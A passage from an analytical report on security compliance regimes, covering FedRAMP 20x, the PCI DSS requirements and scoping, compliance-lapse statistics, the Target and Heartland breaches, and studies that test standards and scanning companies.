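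FedRAMP 20x replaces these descriptions with Key Security Indicators, short requirements that providers check with software as far as possible. There are 56 for low-impact services and 61 for moderate-impact ones, according to the cloud company Knox Systems (2026). For example, an indicator might require every administrator to log in with a second proof of identity. On the older route, the provider describes its login policy and the assessor examines a sample of accounts. Under 20x, the provider can write a script that reads every account's settings and reports the result in a format that an agency's software can process. The assessor then judges whether the script tests the right thing. The provider can rerun the script the next day with almost no extra work.

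The first pilot attracted 26 cloud services. FedRAMP (2025) pointed out that this was more than its former approval board had processed in its last four years. The comparison overstates the pilot's achievement, since the pilot offered only a 12-month authorisation for low-impact services. According to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*, staff finished reviewing only 13 submissions.

FedRAMP has since turned the pilot into a regular route. On 31 August 2026 it opened certification for Class B and Class C, the new names for the low and moderate levels, and providers no longer need an agency sponsor (Coalfire, *FedRAMP 20x Class B and Class C Pipelines Are Open*, 2026). FedRAMP (2026) announced the first full Class C certification on 2 November. It has only proposed a pilot for Class D, the former high level. The compliance company Secureframe reports that FedRAMP will accept new Rev5 applications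 until June 2027 and keep existing Rev5 certifications active until at least the end of 2028, so the two systems will overlap for some time.

Providers on the older route must also change how they handle vulnerabilities. In a June 2026 notice, FedRAMP (2026) called their monthly scans "insufficient" and brought forward new rules to match BOD 26-04, a directive from CISA. From 7 December 2026, every provider must assess whether attackers can probably reach a flaw from the internet and exploit it. Those that are not ready can keep their certification under a corrective plan until 7 March 2027, after which FedRAMP will revoke it. The new rules avoid one of iPost's mistakes by basing a flaw's priority partly on where it is.

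There are still reasons to doubt how rigorous 20x is. The provider designs the automated checks and hires the assessor who reviews them, an arrangement that Coglianese and Lazer expect to make inspection laxer. A check of login settings also would not detect an administrator who misuses a valid account. Even on the older route, FedRAMP (2025) stopped trying to eliminate all risk in its final review while clearing a backlog, and focused instead on giving agencies the information they needed to weigh the risks.

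That approach is reasonable if agencies read the information and act on it. Many of the accreditation files that GAO reviewed in 2004 left out the remaining risk, which gives some reason to worry. Counts of submissions and certifications measure how fast 20x works but not how well it protects data. Comparing intrusions at services certified by the two routes would be a better test, but the first full Class C certification is barely a month old.

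## How the payment card standard PCI DSS works

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) grew out of Visa's own security programmes. Visa released version 1.0 in December 2004, according to Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024). In 2006 Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB founded the PCI Security Standards Council to maintain the standard.

The Council writes the standard, and the card brands use a chain of contracts to determine who must comply. A merchant that wants to take cards signs a contract with a bank, known as its acquirer, which processes the payments and has its own contracts with the brands. Visa's *Account information security program and PCI* makes acquirers responsible for their merchants' compliance, so a merchant that falls short answers to its bank rather than to a government inspector.

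The brands need an arrangement like this because a careless shop would not otherwise bear the full cost of a theft. Thieves use the stolen card details elsewhere, and the issuing banks have to replace the cards. Elavon's *The basics of PCI DSS compliance validation*, an acquirer's guide for merchants, warns of fines from the brands and of charges for investigations, fraudulent purchases and new cards. These charges shift part of the cost back to the shop.

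### The 12 requirements

| Aim | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Secure the network and systems | 1. Firewalls and other network controls; 2. Safe settings on every system |
| Protect card data | 3. Protection of stored data; 4. Encryption of data sent over public networks |
| Manage vulnerabilities | 5. Defences against malware; 6. Secure software and prompt patches |
| Control access | 7. Access only for people who need it; 8. Identification of every user; 9. Physical barriers |
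| Monitor and test | 10. Logs of all access; 11. Regular security tests |
| Maintain policy | 12. Security policies and programmes |

Most of the detail under these headings is prescriptive. Version 3.2.1, which applied until March 2024, divided the 12 headings into 252 requirements and 417 test procedures. Some of the rules stop merchants from storing data that a thief would want. The current version, the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), prohibits merchants from keeping a card's verification code after the bank has authorised the payment, even in encrypted form, so an intruder who later copies the merchant's database will not find the codes.

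An assessor examines documents and settings, watches staff at work and interviews them. The assessor may check only a sample of machines, but must choose the sample without influence from the merchant. The imaginary clinic would have broken this rule by picking the ten machines for its own inspection.

### Audits for large merchants, questionnaires for small ones

How closely a merchant is checked depends mainly on how many card payments it takes. The table gives Visa's thresholds, as described in SecurityMetrics' *Guide to PCI Compliance Merchant Levels* and Zum Rails' *What Is My Data Security Compliance Level*.

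| Level | Visa transactions a year | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 6 million | Yearly assessor's report, penetration test, quarterly remote scan |
| 2 | 1 million to 6 million | Yearly self-assessment questionnaire, on certain conditions |
| 3 | 20,000 to 1 million online | Yearly self-assessment questionnaire |
| 4 | Fewer than 20,000 online, or up to 1 million in all | Self-assessment questionnaire, attestation, quarterly remote scan |

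Even at Level 1, Visa accepts a report by the merchant's own staff if a company officer signs it. At Level 4, the remote scan is the only outside check, and *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2020) found that scanning firms certified websites that still had major vulnerabilities. UBC Finance, the finance office of a Canadian university, tells its departments that an acquirer can hold a small merchant to Level 1 rules if the merchant has had a breach or seems risky.

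Concentrating audits on the largest merchants makes sense because most payments go through them. An older American Banker article, *Visa Updates PCI Compliance Data*, reported that about 1,252 US merchants in the top two levels handled roughly 63% of Visa's transactions. Visa had little data on the smallest merchants, and the regime relies largely on their self-assessments.

### Scoping: real protection or a hidden path

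PCI DSS covers systems that store, process or transmit card data, systems connected to them, and any others that could affect their security. A merchant can therefore reduce the number of systems audited by separating its card systems from the rest of its network (segmentation). The standard recommends this but does not require it.

Suppose a supermarket chain has 2,000 computers, 100 of which are tills and payment servers. If every computer can reach every other, all 2,000 are in scope for PCI DSS. The chain then puts the 100 behind a firewall that blocks all traffic from the other 1,900. If the firewall works, an attacker who infects an office laptop cannot reach the card data from it, and the chain has a smaller network to defend and a cheaper audit.

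Now suppose the same login server controls access to both sides. The chain leaves it out of the assessment because it holds no card data. An attacker who takes over that server can create an administrator's account and use it to sign in to the payment servers. The attacker could then steal the card data even if all 100 assessed machines met every requirement. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Guidance for PCI DSS Scoping and Network Segmentation* (2017) describes a common pattern in which attackers enter through systems that the merchant judged out of scope and work their way to the card data.

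The Council's rules address this problem by treating a system as out of scope only if it could not affect the security of card data even after an attacker had taken control of it. The login server fails that test. Merchants that rely on segmentation must also have testers try to break through it at least once a year. But the merchant decides which systems are in scope, and the assessor has to notice any that were left out. In *Council CTO Discusses Scoping and Segmentation Guidance*, the Council's Troy Leach said that breach investigations kept finding companies that had not known card data was on the compromised systems.

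A safer way to shrink the scope is to get rid of the data. Some terminals encrypt the card number as they read it, and the shop's computers never hold the key. Using an approved system of this kind greatly reduces the number of requirements that apply. An encrypted database stored beside its key stays in scope, and an intruder who found both could still read the data.

### How quickly compliance lapses

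Verizon's series is one of the few sources on what happens to controls after a merchant passes an assessment. It draws on interim checks that assessors carry out several months before the annual assessment, and nearly all the organisations in it had passed an earlier one.

| Year | Organisations with every control in place | Average share of controls missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
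| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

Verizon first published the 2017 figure as 52.5%, the number in Digital Transactions' *Full PCI Compliance Drops for the First Time in Six Years*. The latest published figure seems to be 14.3%, which Verizon's *PCI DSS requirements for banks*, written after the 2024 report, still cites.

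The share of organisations in full compliance fell by about three-quarters between 2016 and 2023, yet the average organisation was missing a smaller share of its controls in 2023 than in 2016. Full compliance is hard to achieve. An organisation with an independent 99% chance of meeting each of 252 requirements would meet all of them only about 8% of the time. Headlines have sometimes presented this compliance measure as a measure of security, as in Security Magazine's *Only 1 in 4 global organizations keep cardholder payment data secure*.

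However, not all of the missing controls were trivial. In 2023, 38.5% of organisations fell short on vulnerability scans, 27.7% on their inventory of systems and 24.6% on patching. By contrast, 90.5% fully met the requirement to encrypt card data sent over public networks. Encryption tends to keep working once it is set up, while scanning and patching need repeated effort. Coglianese and Lazer's point about routine habits would lead us to expect this difference.

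The most recent figures come from a weak sample. Verizon and five other assessment companies supplied draft reports on their own clients, so the sample leaves out the many merchants that only fill in questionnaires. Verizon does not know what share of the world's assessments it covers, and acknowledges that the sample is biased. Clients that pay for an interim check may be unusually careful, or they may already suspect a problem. Verizon also sells PCI consulting and assessments, so it gains business when compliance looks difficult.

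Verizon does not give the number of organisations, but the percentages fit 9 out of 63 for 2023 and 11 out of 34 for 2022. Even if these had been random samples, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 25% in 2023 and from 19% to 49% in 2022. The earlier decline is probably based on more data, since the database was growing by about 400 reports a year around 2017. Verizon attributes part of the 2023 drop to the work of moving to version 4.0. The data support the conclusion that lapses between assessments are common, but not that compliance collapsed in 2023.

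### What version 4.0 changed

The Council published version 4.0 in March 2022 and retired version 3.2.1 two years later. The new version had 64 new requirements, according to Verizon (2023), and many of them became compulsory only on 31 March 2025. The Council published the current version, 4.0.1, in June 2024 with small corrections. One correction restored the rule from version 3.2.1 that the 30-day patching deadline applies only to critical vulnerabilities.

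*Your Journey Through Key New PCI DSS v4.x Requirements* (Young, 2024), a presentation by one of the Council's managers, describes several of the additions. Merchants must use technical defences against phishing and use software to review their access logs. Their internal vulnerability scans must be "authenticated", which means the scanner logs in to each machine and reads what is installed, instead of inferring it from the outside.

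PCI DSS now also requires merchants to keep a list of the scripts on their payment pages, authorise each one and watch for tampering. Scripts are small programs, and online shops load them from other companies to run chat windows, advertising and visitor statistics. If an attacker alters one, it can copy a card number as the customer types it, before the shop has encrypted or stored anything. In 2018 attackers used this method on a global airline's website and affected 380,000 transactions. The requirement became compulsory more than six years after that breach.

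Version 4.0 also introduced the "customised approach". Most requirements now come with a stated objective, and a firm may meet the objective by its own means. Suppose a firm rebuilds its payment servers every night from a fresh, fully patched copy instead of patching each server in place. Under the customised approach, it would have to:

1. document the control and analyse the risk it addresses;
2. test the control and keep evidence that it goes on working;
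3. give all of this to an assessor, who devises new tests to decide whether the control meets the objective.

The customised approach is for a firm that could meet a requirement as written but prefers another method, whereas the older "compensating control" is for a firm that has a legitimate technical or business reason why it cannot. An assessor who helped to design a customised control is not allowed to test it. Firms that only fill in a questionnaire cannot use the customised approach, and it cannot be used for some requirements. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach* recommends it only for organisations with strong risk management.

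This adds an outcome-based option to a mostly prescriptive standard. A capable firm could avoid spending money on a control that its own design has made unnecessary. But the assessor has a harder job, with no fixed test to apply and a client who is paying for the verdict. Verizon considers the judgement that a requirement is in place to be largely subjective, even under the ordinary rules.

### The claim that enforcement is weak

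Park and Hastings (2025), in *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS*, argue that merchants neglect the standard because the penalties are too small. They give PCI DSS a success rate of 32%, compared with 92% for the US health privacy law HIPAA, 87% for the EU data protection regulation GDPR and 70% for the EU cybersecurity directive NIS2. They report that success rates were higher where enforcement was stronger.

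The four rates measure different things. The PCI DSS figure is the share of organisations that had every control in place in 2022, according to Verizon. The NIS2 figure is a projection of how many of the 27 member states would have written the directive into national law by the end of 2025, so it measures action by governments rather than companies.

For HIPAA and GDPR, Park and Hastings start from the number of organisations that regulators penalised. US officials penalised 22 in 2022, out of an estimated 2.5 to 3 million subject to HIPAA, or about 7 to 9 per million. Park and Hastings subtract this per-million rate from 100 as if it were a percentage, and arrive at about 92%. A regulator that never penalised anyone would score 100%, while one that penalised 300 organisations out of 3 million would score zero. Because the formula gives higher scores to weaker enforcement, it is useless for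 testing whether strong enforcement works. They also cite surveys in which only 30% of organisations in 2018 and 42% in 2019 could answer personal data requests within GDPR's deadline. Those figures are much closer to the one for PCI DSS, but Park and Hastings set them aside as too early.

The comparison of penalties is nearly as weak. It compares PCI fines of $5,000 to $100,000 a month, figures taken from companies' blogs, with the legal maximums under the other regimes. For a company with Meta's revenue of $134.9 billion, the highest PCI fine would be $1.2 million a year, while GDPR would allow $5.4 billion. However, the PCI figure leaves out what a merchant may owe for card fraud after a breach. HIPAA also doesn't fit the pattern, because it has the highest success rate but the second-lowest fines. Park and Hastings suggest that publicity, imprisonment and the loss of professional licences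 make up for the low fines, but four cases are too few to separate those influences.

Their argument about acquirers is stronger and does not depend on these calculations. An acquirer earns money from the merchants it is supposed to police and may lose a client by being strict. Park and Hastings recommend an independent supervisor and public disclosure of who complies, rather than higher fines, which might lead some merchants to stop taking cards. Verizon's interim checks suggest another weakness. A merchant that lets its scans lapse after the annual assessment may face no consequence if it catches up before the next one. To find out whether tougher acquirers have safer merchants, researchers would need to know how often each acquirer imposes fines, but the Council does not even publish a schedule of fines.

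## Breaches at firms certified as compliant

Verizon's interim checks show that many merchants let controls lapse within months of an assessment, and some have lost card data in that time. When the retailer Target disclosed a huge theft in December 2013, Digital Transactions described a growing list of companies, Target included, that had passed their annual PCI inspection less than a year before reporting a breach. Either the standard had no rule that would have stopped the thieves, or the assessor missed that the firm was breaking such a rule, and Target's case includes both kinds of failure.

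### Target: from a refrigeration contractor to the tills

Target passed its assessment in September 2013. Its finance chief told a Senate committee that the company had met about 300 separate requirements (Mulligan, 2014, *Written Testimony*). By mid-December thieves had taken 40 million card accounts and the contact details of up to 70 million people, and at least 12 million people were in both groups. The fullest public reconstruction is the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). Parts of the story are uncertain because Target had not finished its own investigation, so the committee's majority staff worked from press reports and outside analyses.

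The thieves started with Fazio Mechanical Services, a Pennsylvania refrigeration contractor that used Target's network for billing and project management. At least two months before the breach, they sent Fazio infected emails and stole its login. Fazio's free antivirus product did not scan in real time. The thieves entered Target's network on 12 November.

Version 2.0 of PCI DSS, the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry (PCI) Data Security Standard* (2010), was then in force. It did not cover Fazio's own computers, because its rules on suppliers applied only where a merchant shared card data with them. It required a second proof of identity for remote access to payment networks, but a former manager said that Target rarely asked this of minor contractors, and the billing system was not formally part of the payment network. An assessor could have noticed in September that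 contractors logged in with only a password, but would have had no grounds to fail Target if the billing system was out of scope. Merchants also had to keep suppliers' remote access switched off except when it was needed, but the assessor only had to confirm that Target's written policy required this.

In March 2014 Target was still investigating how the thieves had got from the edge of its network to the tills. One theory is that they used a default account in management software. Version 2.0 of the payment card standard, PCI DSS, required merchants to change default passwords, and assessors tested this by trying to log in to a sample of machines. If the theory is right, a large enough sample might have exposed the problem.

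The more serious weakness was that the thieves could reach the tills at all. Segmentation was optional in version 2.0, as it is today. If a merchant used it to narrow the assessment, the assessor had to confirm that the separation was adequate, but could choose how. Target said in its annual report that the certificate covered the part of its network that handled card data, which suggests that the assessor had accepted some form of separation.

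Within days of the breach, Target hired Verizon to test its network much more deeply. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) later obtained the confidential report, whose authenticity Target would neither confirm nor deny. The consultants found no controls limiting access to the tills from inside the network. They took control of a deli scale in one store and used it to communicate with the tills in another. They gained administrator rights through default and weak passwords, and within a week had cracked 472,308 of 547,470 passwords, or 86%. They also got into some unpatched systems without a password. Target had been scanning thoroughly for vulnerabilities, but fixed what it found late or not at all.

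These findings are hard to reconcile with the September certificate. If Target had no segmentation, the rules covered its whole network, and the default passwords and missing patches broke them. If it did have segmentation, it did not work in December. Some controls may have lapsed after September, but it is unlikely that so many barriers and passwords were sound then.

An annual assessment could therefore have exposed the open route to the tills if somebody had tried to use it. Version 2.0 required a yearly penetration test, which the merchant's own staff could carry out if they were qualified and independent of the people who ran the systems. The result of such a test depends heavily on where it starts. Verizon tested Target's defences from the internet in February 2014 and could not take control of any system. Target had made repairs by then, but even a strong perimeter would have done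 little to stop thieves who already had a contractor's password.

According to KrebsOnSecurity (2014), the thieves tested their malware on a small number of tills between 15 and 28 November and had installed it on most tills by 30 November. The malware copied card details from a till's working memory before the till encrypted them.

PCI DSS had no rule aimed directly at this technique. Its encryption rules covered stored card numbers and numbers crossing public networks, but not numbers in a till's memory. The FBI had known of such malware since 2011, and Visa had reportedly warned retailers about it in April and August 2013. The closest rule required merchants to run software that compared critical files at least once a week and raised an alarm if anything had changed. That software should have run about twice on the trial tills before the thieves infected the rest. But the merchant decided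 which files to watch, at least for its own custom programs. An assessor could check in September that the software was running without learning whether it would detect this malware.

The theft did not affect Target's Canadian stores. In written answers printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches* (2015), Mulligan explained that Canada required chip cards, from which the malware could not have captured the same information. PCI DSS did not require chips. The Canadian tills also ran different software, so chips may not fully explain the difference. Even so, the comparison is evidence against a claim by Bob Russo, general manager of the PCI Security Standards Council. He said in Infosecurity Magazine's *The Perfect Target* that nothing so far pointed to a shortcoming in the standard, though he added that it was too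 early to be sure.

On 30 November the thieves put a second program on one of Target's servers to carry the stolen data out. A detection system made by the security firm FireEye sent urgent alerts that day, and again on 2 December when the thieves installed a new version. Ordinary antivirus software had flagged the same server around 28 November. FireEye's product could delete malware automatically, but Target's staff had not allowed it to. The alerts came early enough to stop the theft before any card data had left the network, according to a Bloomberg Businessweek report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach* (2014).

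Accounts differ on what Target's staff did next. *The Target Data Breach* (Weiss and Miller, 2014) cites Businessweek's report that specialists in Bangalore passed the warning to headquarters, which did nothing. The magazine had interviewed more than ten former employees, according to MPR News' *How Target blew the data breach* (2014). Mulligan testified that security staff had evaluated some of the intruders' activity, and that Target was questioning their judgement. Target's systems logged more than a billion events a day, which software narrowed to a few hundred for people to review. The FireEye alert carried only the generic name "malware.binary", so staff could have taken it for a false alarm if they saw many like it.

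For this step, Version 2.0 required a detection system that alerted staff, daily reviews of security logs, people on call around the clock and a response plan that covered such alerts. The assessor confirmed that the system was set up to send alerts, read the plan and looked at the records of an earlier incident or alert. Target could have met all of these requirements in September and still made the wrong decision in November. Merchants also had to test their plans every year, but the assessor only had to verify that they had done so. A surprise drill would have been better evidence of how staff would react.

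From 2 December, the thieves sent out 11 gigabytes of data over about two weeks, during the day, when heavy traffic would help hide it. They used FTP, an old, unencrypted file transfer method, and at least one of the receiving servers was in Russia. PCI DSS required merchants to block all traffic from their card systems to the internet unless they had explicitly authorised it. It also listed FTP as an insecure service that needed a business justification.

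An assessor can read firewall rules at any time, so an assessor could have seen a loose rule in September. But the thieves moved the data to other servers inside Target before sending it out. If the assessment excluded those servers, nobody would have checked where they could send files. Target learned of the theft only when the Justice Department called on 12 December.

### Heartland: repeated certificates and one old web form

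Heartland Payment Systems processed card payments for more than 250,000 merchants. *Heartland Payment Systems* (Cheney, 2010), a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, reports what the company's chief executive, Robert Carr, told a workshop about the theft it disclosed in January 2009. The thieves got into the corporate network in late 2007 through a web form whose code was about eight years old. They used SQL injection, which means entering database commands into a form on a badly written website, which then runs them. They spent almost six months evading antivirus software before they reached the separate network that processed payments, where they installed a program that recorded card details passing through it.

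Carr said that approved assessors had certified Heartland several times while the flaw was present, and that the company was certified at the time of the breach. Because the audits were annual, one probably took place while the thieves were already inside. But the flaw was hard to find: the specialist Heartland had to hire after the breach needed six weeks to trace the cause, even knowing that there was something to find.

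Carr concluded that audits need a wide scope, because the thieves had reached the payment systems through a different network. This suggests that the assessments had concentrated on those systems. If so, Heartland had the same problem as the imaginary supermarket chain that left its login server out of the assessment.

By 12 March 2009 Visa had taken Heartland off its public list of compliant service providers. Ellen Richey, Visa's chief enterprise risk officer, explained the decision in a letter to clients. The pseudonymous editor security curmudgeon (2009) posted it to a mailing list as *Letter from Visa regarding Heartland*. Heartland could keep processing Visa payments on probation, with stricter assessments and more monitoring. Visa would fine the banks that sponsored Heartland. To get back on the list, Heartland needed an approved assessor to validate its compliance again and had to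 meet other conditions.

The letter named no requirement that Heartland had broken. Visa withdrew its recognition because of the breach, so banks and merchants had no warning from the list beforehand. To regain recognition, Heartland also had to pass another assessment under the system that had missed the flaw several times, although the extra monitoring made a repeat less likely.

### The defence that no breached firm was compliant

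In a statement quoted by Dissent (2009) in *Pointer*, Visa responded to cases like Heartland's by saying that forensic reviews had not found any compromised company in full compliance at the time of its breach. CU Times' *Visa security executive reaffirms support of data security standard* (2009) reports that Richey repeated the point later that month and called talk of the standard's demise "dangerous to long-term security". She made the same claim in her prepared statement for the 2014 hearing on Target. Verizon similarly said it knew of no confirmed breach in 14 years at an organisation that was fully compliant when the breach occurred, according to Kerner (2018) in *PCI-DSS Compliance Declining, Verizon Reports*.

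This does not contradict Carr, because a firm can be certified without being compliant in Visa and Verizon's sense. A certificate records an assessor's verdict on a past date, whereas they call a firm compliant only if it met every requirement at the moment of the attack.

If the claim is sound, it is strong evidence for the standard. Suppose that compliance gives no protection at all. Breached firms should then be fully compliant about as often as other firms. Verizon's figure for 2019 was 27.9%, or roughly 28%, so a breached firm would have a 72% chance of being non-compliant. For 20 unrelated breaches, the chance that none of the firms was compliant would be:

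0.72²⁰ ≈ 0.0014, or 0.14%

The number 20 is only an illustration, since the public statements do not include a count of the breaches they cover. The result also depends heavily on how common full compliance is.

| Share of firms fully compliant | Chance of finding none among 20 breached firms |
|---|---|
| 11.1% (reported by Verizon in 2013) | 9.5% |
| 27.9% (2019) | 0.14% |
| 55.4% (2016) | About 1 in 10 million |

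If thieves mostly steal from the small merchants that Verizon's sample leaves out, the compliance rate among likely victims could be lower than any of these figures, and finding no compliant firm among those breached would be less surprising.

A bigger problem is that the calculation assumes firms face the same check before and after a breach. Before a breach, an assessor paid by the firm may look at a sample of machines and go through a long list of requirements. Afterwards, an investigator knows that something went wrong and searches the affected systems until they find the cause. Let *s* be the share of firms passing the ordinary check that would also pass this stricter one. If compliance gives no protection, the chance of finding no compliant firm among the 20 is (1 − 0.28*s*)²⁰.

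| Share that would also pass the stricter check (*s*) | Chance of finding none among 20 breached firms |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.14% |
| 50% | 4.9% |
| 25% | 23% |
| 10% | 57% |

A low value of *s* is plausible, since even a 1% risk of missing each requirement leaves only about 8% of firms fully compliant. With *s* that low, one should expect every breached firm on record to have been non-compliant, whether or not the standard works.

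The theft itself can also count as a violation. Version 2.0 prohibited unauthorised traffic from the card systems to the internet, which thieves create when they send card numbers to their own server. The rule could be read more narrowly, as covering only firewall settings, and then a firm with the right settings would have complied even if the thieves found a permitted channel. But an investigator who reads it broadly will find every firm robbed in this way non-compliant, so *s* will be zero and the claim cannot be wrong.

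The evidence on monitoring is similarly hard to interpret. Verizon found that only 8.4% of organisations with a confirmed card breach had met the requirement to track and monitor access, and treated this as a sign of how much monitoring matters. It may well matter, as Target's missed alerts suggest, but an intrusion that went unnoticed for weeks is itself a reason for an investigator to conclude that the monitoring was inadequate.

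A fair test would send the same investigators, with the same instructions, to a random sample of firms that had not been breached. If 28% of those passed and none of the breached firms did, Visa and Verizon would have a strong case. Even then, another factor, such as a larger budget, might explain why some firms had both better compliance and better security.

The defence that no breached firm was compliant also implies that every breached firm with a certificate either was certified wrongly or fell out of compliance before the certificate expired. Banks and customers can see only the certificate, not whether a firm meets every requirement on a given day, so this defence of the standard makes the certificate less useful to them.

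### The breaches that did not happen

The breaches at Target and Heartland show that a certified firm can lose millions of card numbers, but not how many thefts PCI DSS prevented. Suppose 1,000 certified firms suffer 10 breaches in a year. The standard prevented 20 breaches if the same firms would have suffered 30 without it, but none if they would have suffered 10 anyway. To find out which is true, researchers need to know how often similar firms without the controls lose data, which they cannot learn by investigating only the firms that were breached.

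Individual cases can still provide limited evidence about particular rules. The ban on keeping magnetic-stripe data after a payment, for example, probably reduced the damage at Target. Visa had campaigned against such storage since 2006, and Richey testified that by March 2013 all the largest merchants had confirmed that they no longer kept the data. Target's thieves had to capture each card as a customer used it, and they got only cards used between 27 November and 18 December. If Target had stored stripe data from earlier years, they could have copied many more cards at once. But as Richey acknowledged, the more sophisticated criminals had by then turned to stealing data in transit, and three weeks of such theft at Target exposed 40 million accounts.

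## Testing the standards and the assessors

After a breach, it is often hard to tell whether the standard or the assessor was at fault. One research team tested standards by looking for weaknesses that would remain even if organisations followed them perfectly. Another tested assessors by building a deliberately insecure online shop and asking scanning companies to certify it.

### Reading three standards line by line

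*Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) examined three US standards. IRS Publication 1075 protects federal tax records held by government agencies, PCI DSS (then in version 3.2) protects card data, and CIP 007-6 covers the security of computer systems on the electric grid.

Six researchers, with an average of 14 years' experience in security, each read the tax standard independently. They logged every passage that could leave an organisation insecure if followed exactly, then compared notes and dropped any issue they did not all agree on. Their agreement score was 0.815, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Smaller groups then read the other two standards.

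The researchers found 148 issues and sorted them by root cause.

| Root cause | Tax records | Payment cards | Electric grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data vulnerability: following the rule leaves data exposed | 37 | 7 | 1 |
| Under-defined process: the rule omits details that security depends on | 27 | 29 | 20 |
| Ambiguous specification: some reasonable readings are unsafe | 14 | 10 | 0 |
| Unenforceable control: nobody could enforce the rule as written | 3 | 0 | 0 |
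| **Total** | **81** | **46** | **21** |

They rated 28 of the 148 as high or extremely high risk. For example, the tax standard included steps for restoring a system from backups after an intrusion but did not require technicians to check the backups first. An agency could follow the procedure exactly and reinstall the intruder's malware. PCI DSS required merchants to fix the weaknesses that penetration testers found, but it set no deadline and assigned no one responsibility for the fixes. A merchant could therefore pay for a good test and leave the weaknesses unfixed for months.

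Some rules made security worse. The tax standard required people to change their passwords regularly, which encourages them to write the new ones down near their desks. The rule was in a section the IRS had copied from older versions of NIST's catalogue of controls, which federal agencies use under FISMA. NIST had since updated the catalogue twice. The copied section contained about half of the issues in the tax standard.

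Two PCI DSS audit checks also applied only to merchants that chose to use certain monitoring tools, so merchants without the tools passed automatically. The researchers rated this as low risk, but it discourages firms from looking for problems. Coglianese and Lazer warned that enforcement can have the same effect.

### What the practitioners made of it

Four practitioners then checked 49 of the issues, a selection that favoured the most serious. Two worked on compliance for New York City's cyber command, one had long experience assessing firms against PCI DSS, and one had helped write the grid standards. They confirmed 36, meaning they had seen the problem or its effects in practice. They called ten plausible and rejected three.

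The tax and card experts confirmed 35 of their 40 issues, but the grid expert confirmed only one of nine and called seven plausible, partly because other documents in the same family of standards fill some of the gaps. He also pointed out a flaw the researchers had missed. The grid rules require less of smaller power producers, so an attacker can use public information to work out which controls a site may lack.

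Some concerns were rejected because of safeguards that the standard did not require. The New York officials dismissed a concern about background checks because the city already gathered records from everywhere an applicant had lived or worked. Another agency could comply with the standard without gathering those records.

The panel was small, with only four experts, and the researchers recruited them through business cards and personal contacts, according to a companion paper, *How to Hack Compliance* (2020). Because the issues selected for the panel tended to be serious, the 73% confirmation rate may not hold for the other 99 issues. The study also does not show that any of these issues had caused a breach. Its main assumption, that organisations follow the text literally, is more realistic than it sounds, because all four experts had first-hand experience of auditors using these documents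 as line-by-line checklists.

Stevens and colleagues then tried to report the flaws but found no clear way to do so. They contacted the IRS nine times in three months and received only automated replies. The organisations that catalogue software vulnerabilities said flaws in a compliance document were outside their remit. Staff at the Department of Homeland Security were interested until the department's external affairs office told them to stop communicating with the researchers.

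The card industry was more receptive, but the researchers reached its working group only through a member organisation. They heard that version 4 would adopt their recommendation to apply the standard to a merchant's whole network. The published version still lets merchants narrow the assessment by segmenting their networks.

### An insecure shop and six scanning companies

*Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* tests the assessors instead. For the study, Sazzadur Rahaman, Gang Wang and Danfeng Yao built a realistic online shop in 2019 with 35 planted weaknesses. Six involved how the shop stored data, such as leaving card numbers unencrypted in its database, and no outside scan could have found them. A scanner could find the other 29, and the card industry's rules required merchants to fix 26 of those.

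The researchers used six scanning companies, four of them on the PCI Council's approved list. After each company's first scan, they fixed only what the company required and ordered another scan, repeating this until the company certified the shop. Companies 1 and 4 in the table shared one scanning system, so they produced the same results.

| Company | Price | Approved by the Council | Weaknesses found (of 29) | Weaknesses left when certified |
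|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| 5 | $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| 1 and 4 | $2,995 and $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| 6 | $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 |

All six companies certified a shop that was still insecure. Even the strictest left seven weaknesses in place, all of which the rules required a merchant to fix. The $250 scan left fewer weaknesses than the $2,995 one, so price was a poor guide to quality.

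Some of these failures were technical. No company found either of the two login forms that were open to SQL injection, the method thieves used to get into Heartland, though each company sent the shop between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests. Of four general-purpose website scanners, only one found one of the two forms. Stricter supervision would not have made these flaws easy to detect from outside.

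Some companies also chose not to act on what they found. All six noticed that the shop's database was open to the internet, which should have meant an automatic fail, but four certified the shop without asking for a repair.

The company that found the most weaknesses also reported an SQL injection flaw that did not exist, and the researchers had to rewrite working code to satisfy the company. After that, even an honest merchant might prefer a more lenient scanner.

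The researchers next wrote a scanner that could check live websites for 17 of the weaknesses without disrupting them. They ran it on 1,203 sites that accepted card payments and found that 1,031 of them (86%) had at least one violation that should have disqualified them, and 43% had two or more.

The 86% depends heavily on one kind of violation. On 63% of the sites, the home page loaded a script from another company without checking whether anyone had altered it. Altered scripts can steal card numbers, but customers may not enter them on the home page. Clearer violations were less common, with 14% of sites failing to send visitors to an encrypted connection and 5% leaving a database port open to the internet. The researchers also assumed that most of the sites had passed a scan. If a site had not passed one, that would suggest a failure by the merchant's bank, which is supposed to ask for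 the results.

The experiment did not cover on-site audits, which only the largest merchants need. It tested a handful of the 97 scanning companies then on the approved list, and it predates version 4.0 of the standard. Outside scans also cover very little of what a small merchant declares. The researchers judged that a scanner could automatically verify the answers to 31 of the 340 questions in the longest self-assessment questionnaire. For the rest, the bank largely has to trust the merchant.

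The PCI Council told the researchers that it keeps changing the test websites it uses to qualify scanning companies, so that the companies cannot learn the answers. It also warns or removes companies after feedback from their customers. Such feedback is a weak safeguard against leniency, because a merchant that got an easy pass has little reason to complain.

### Why an assessor may be lenient

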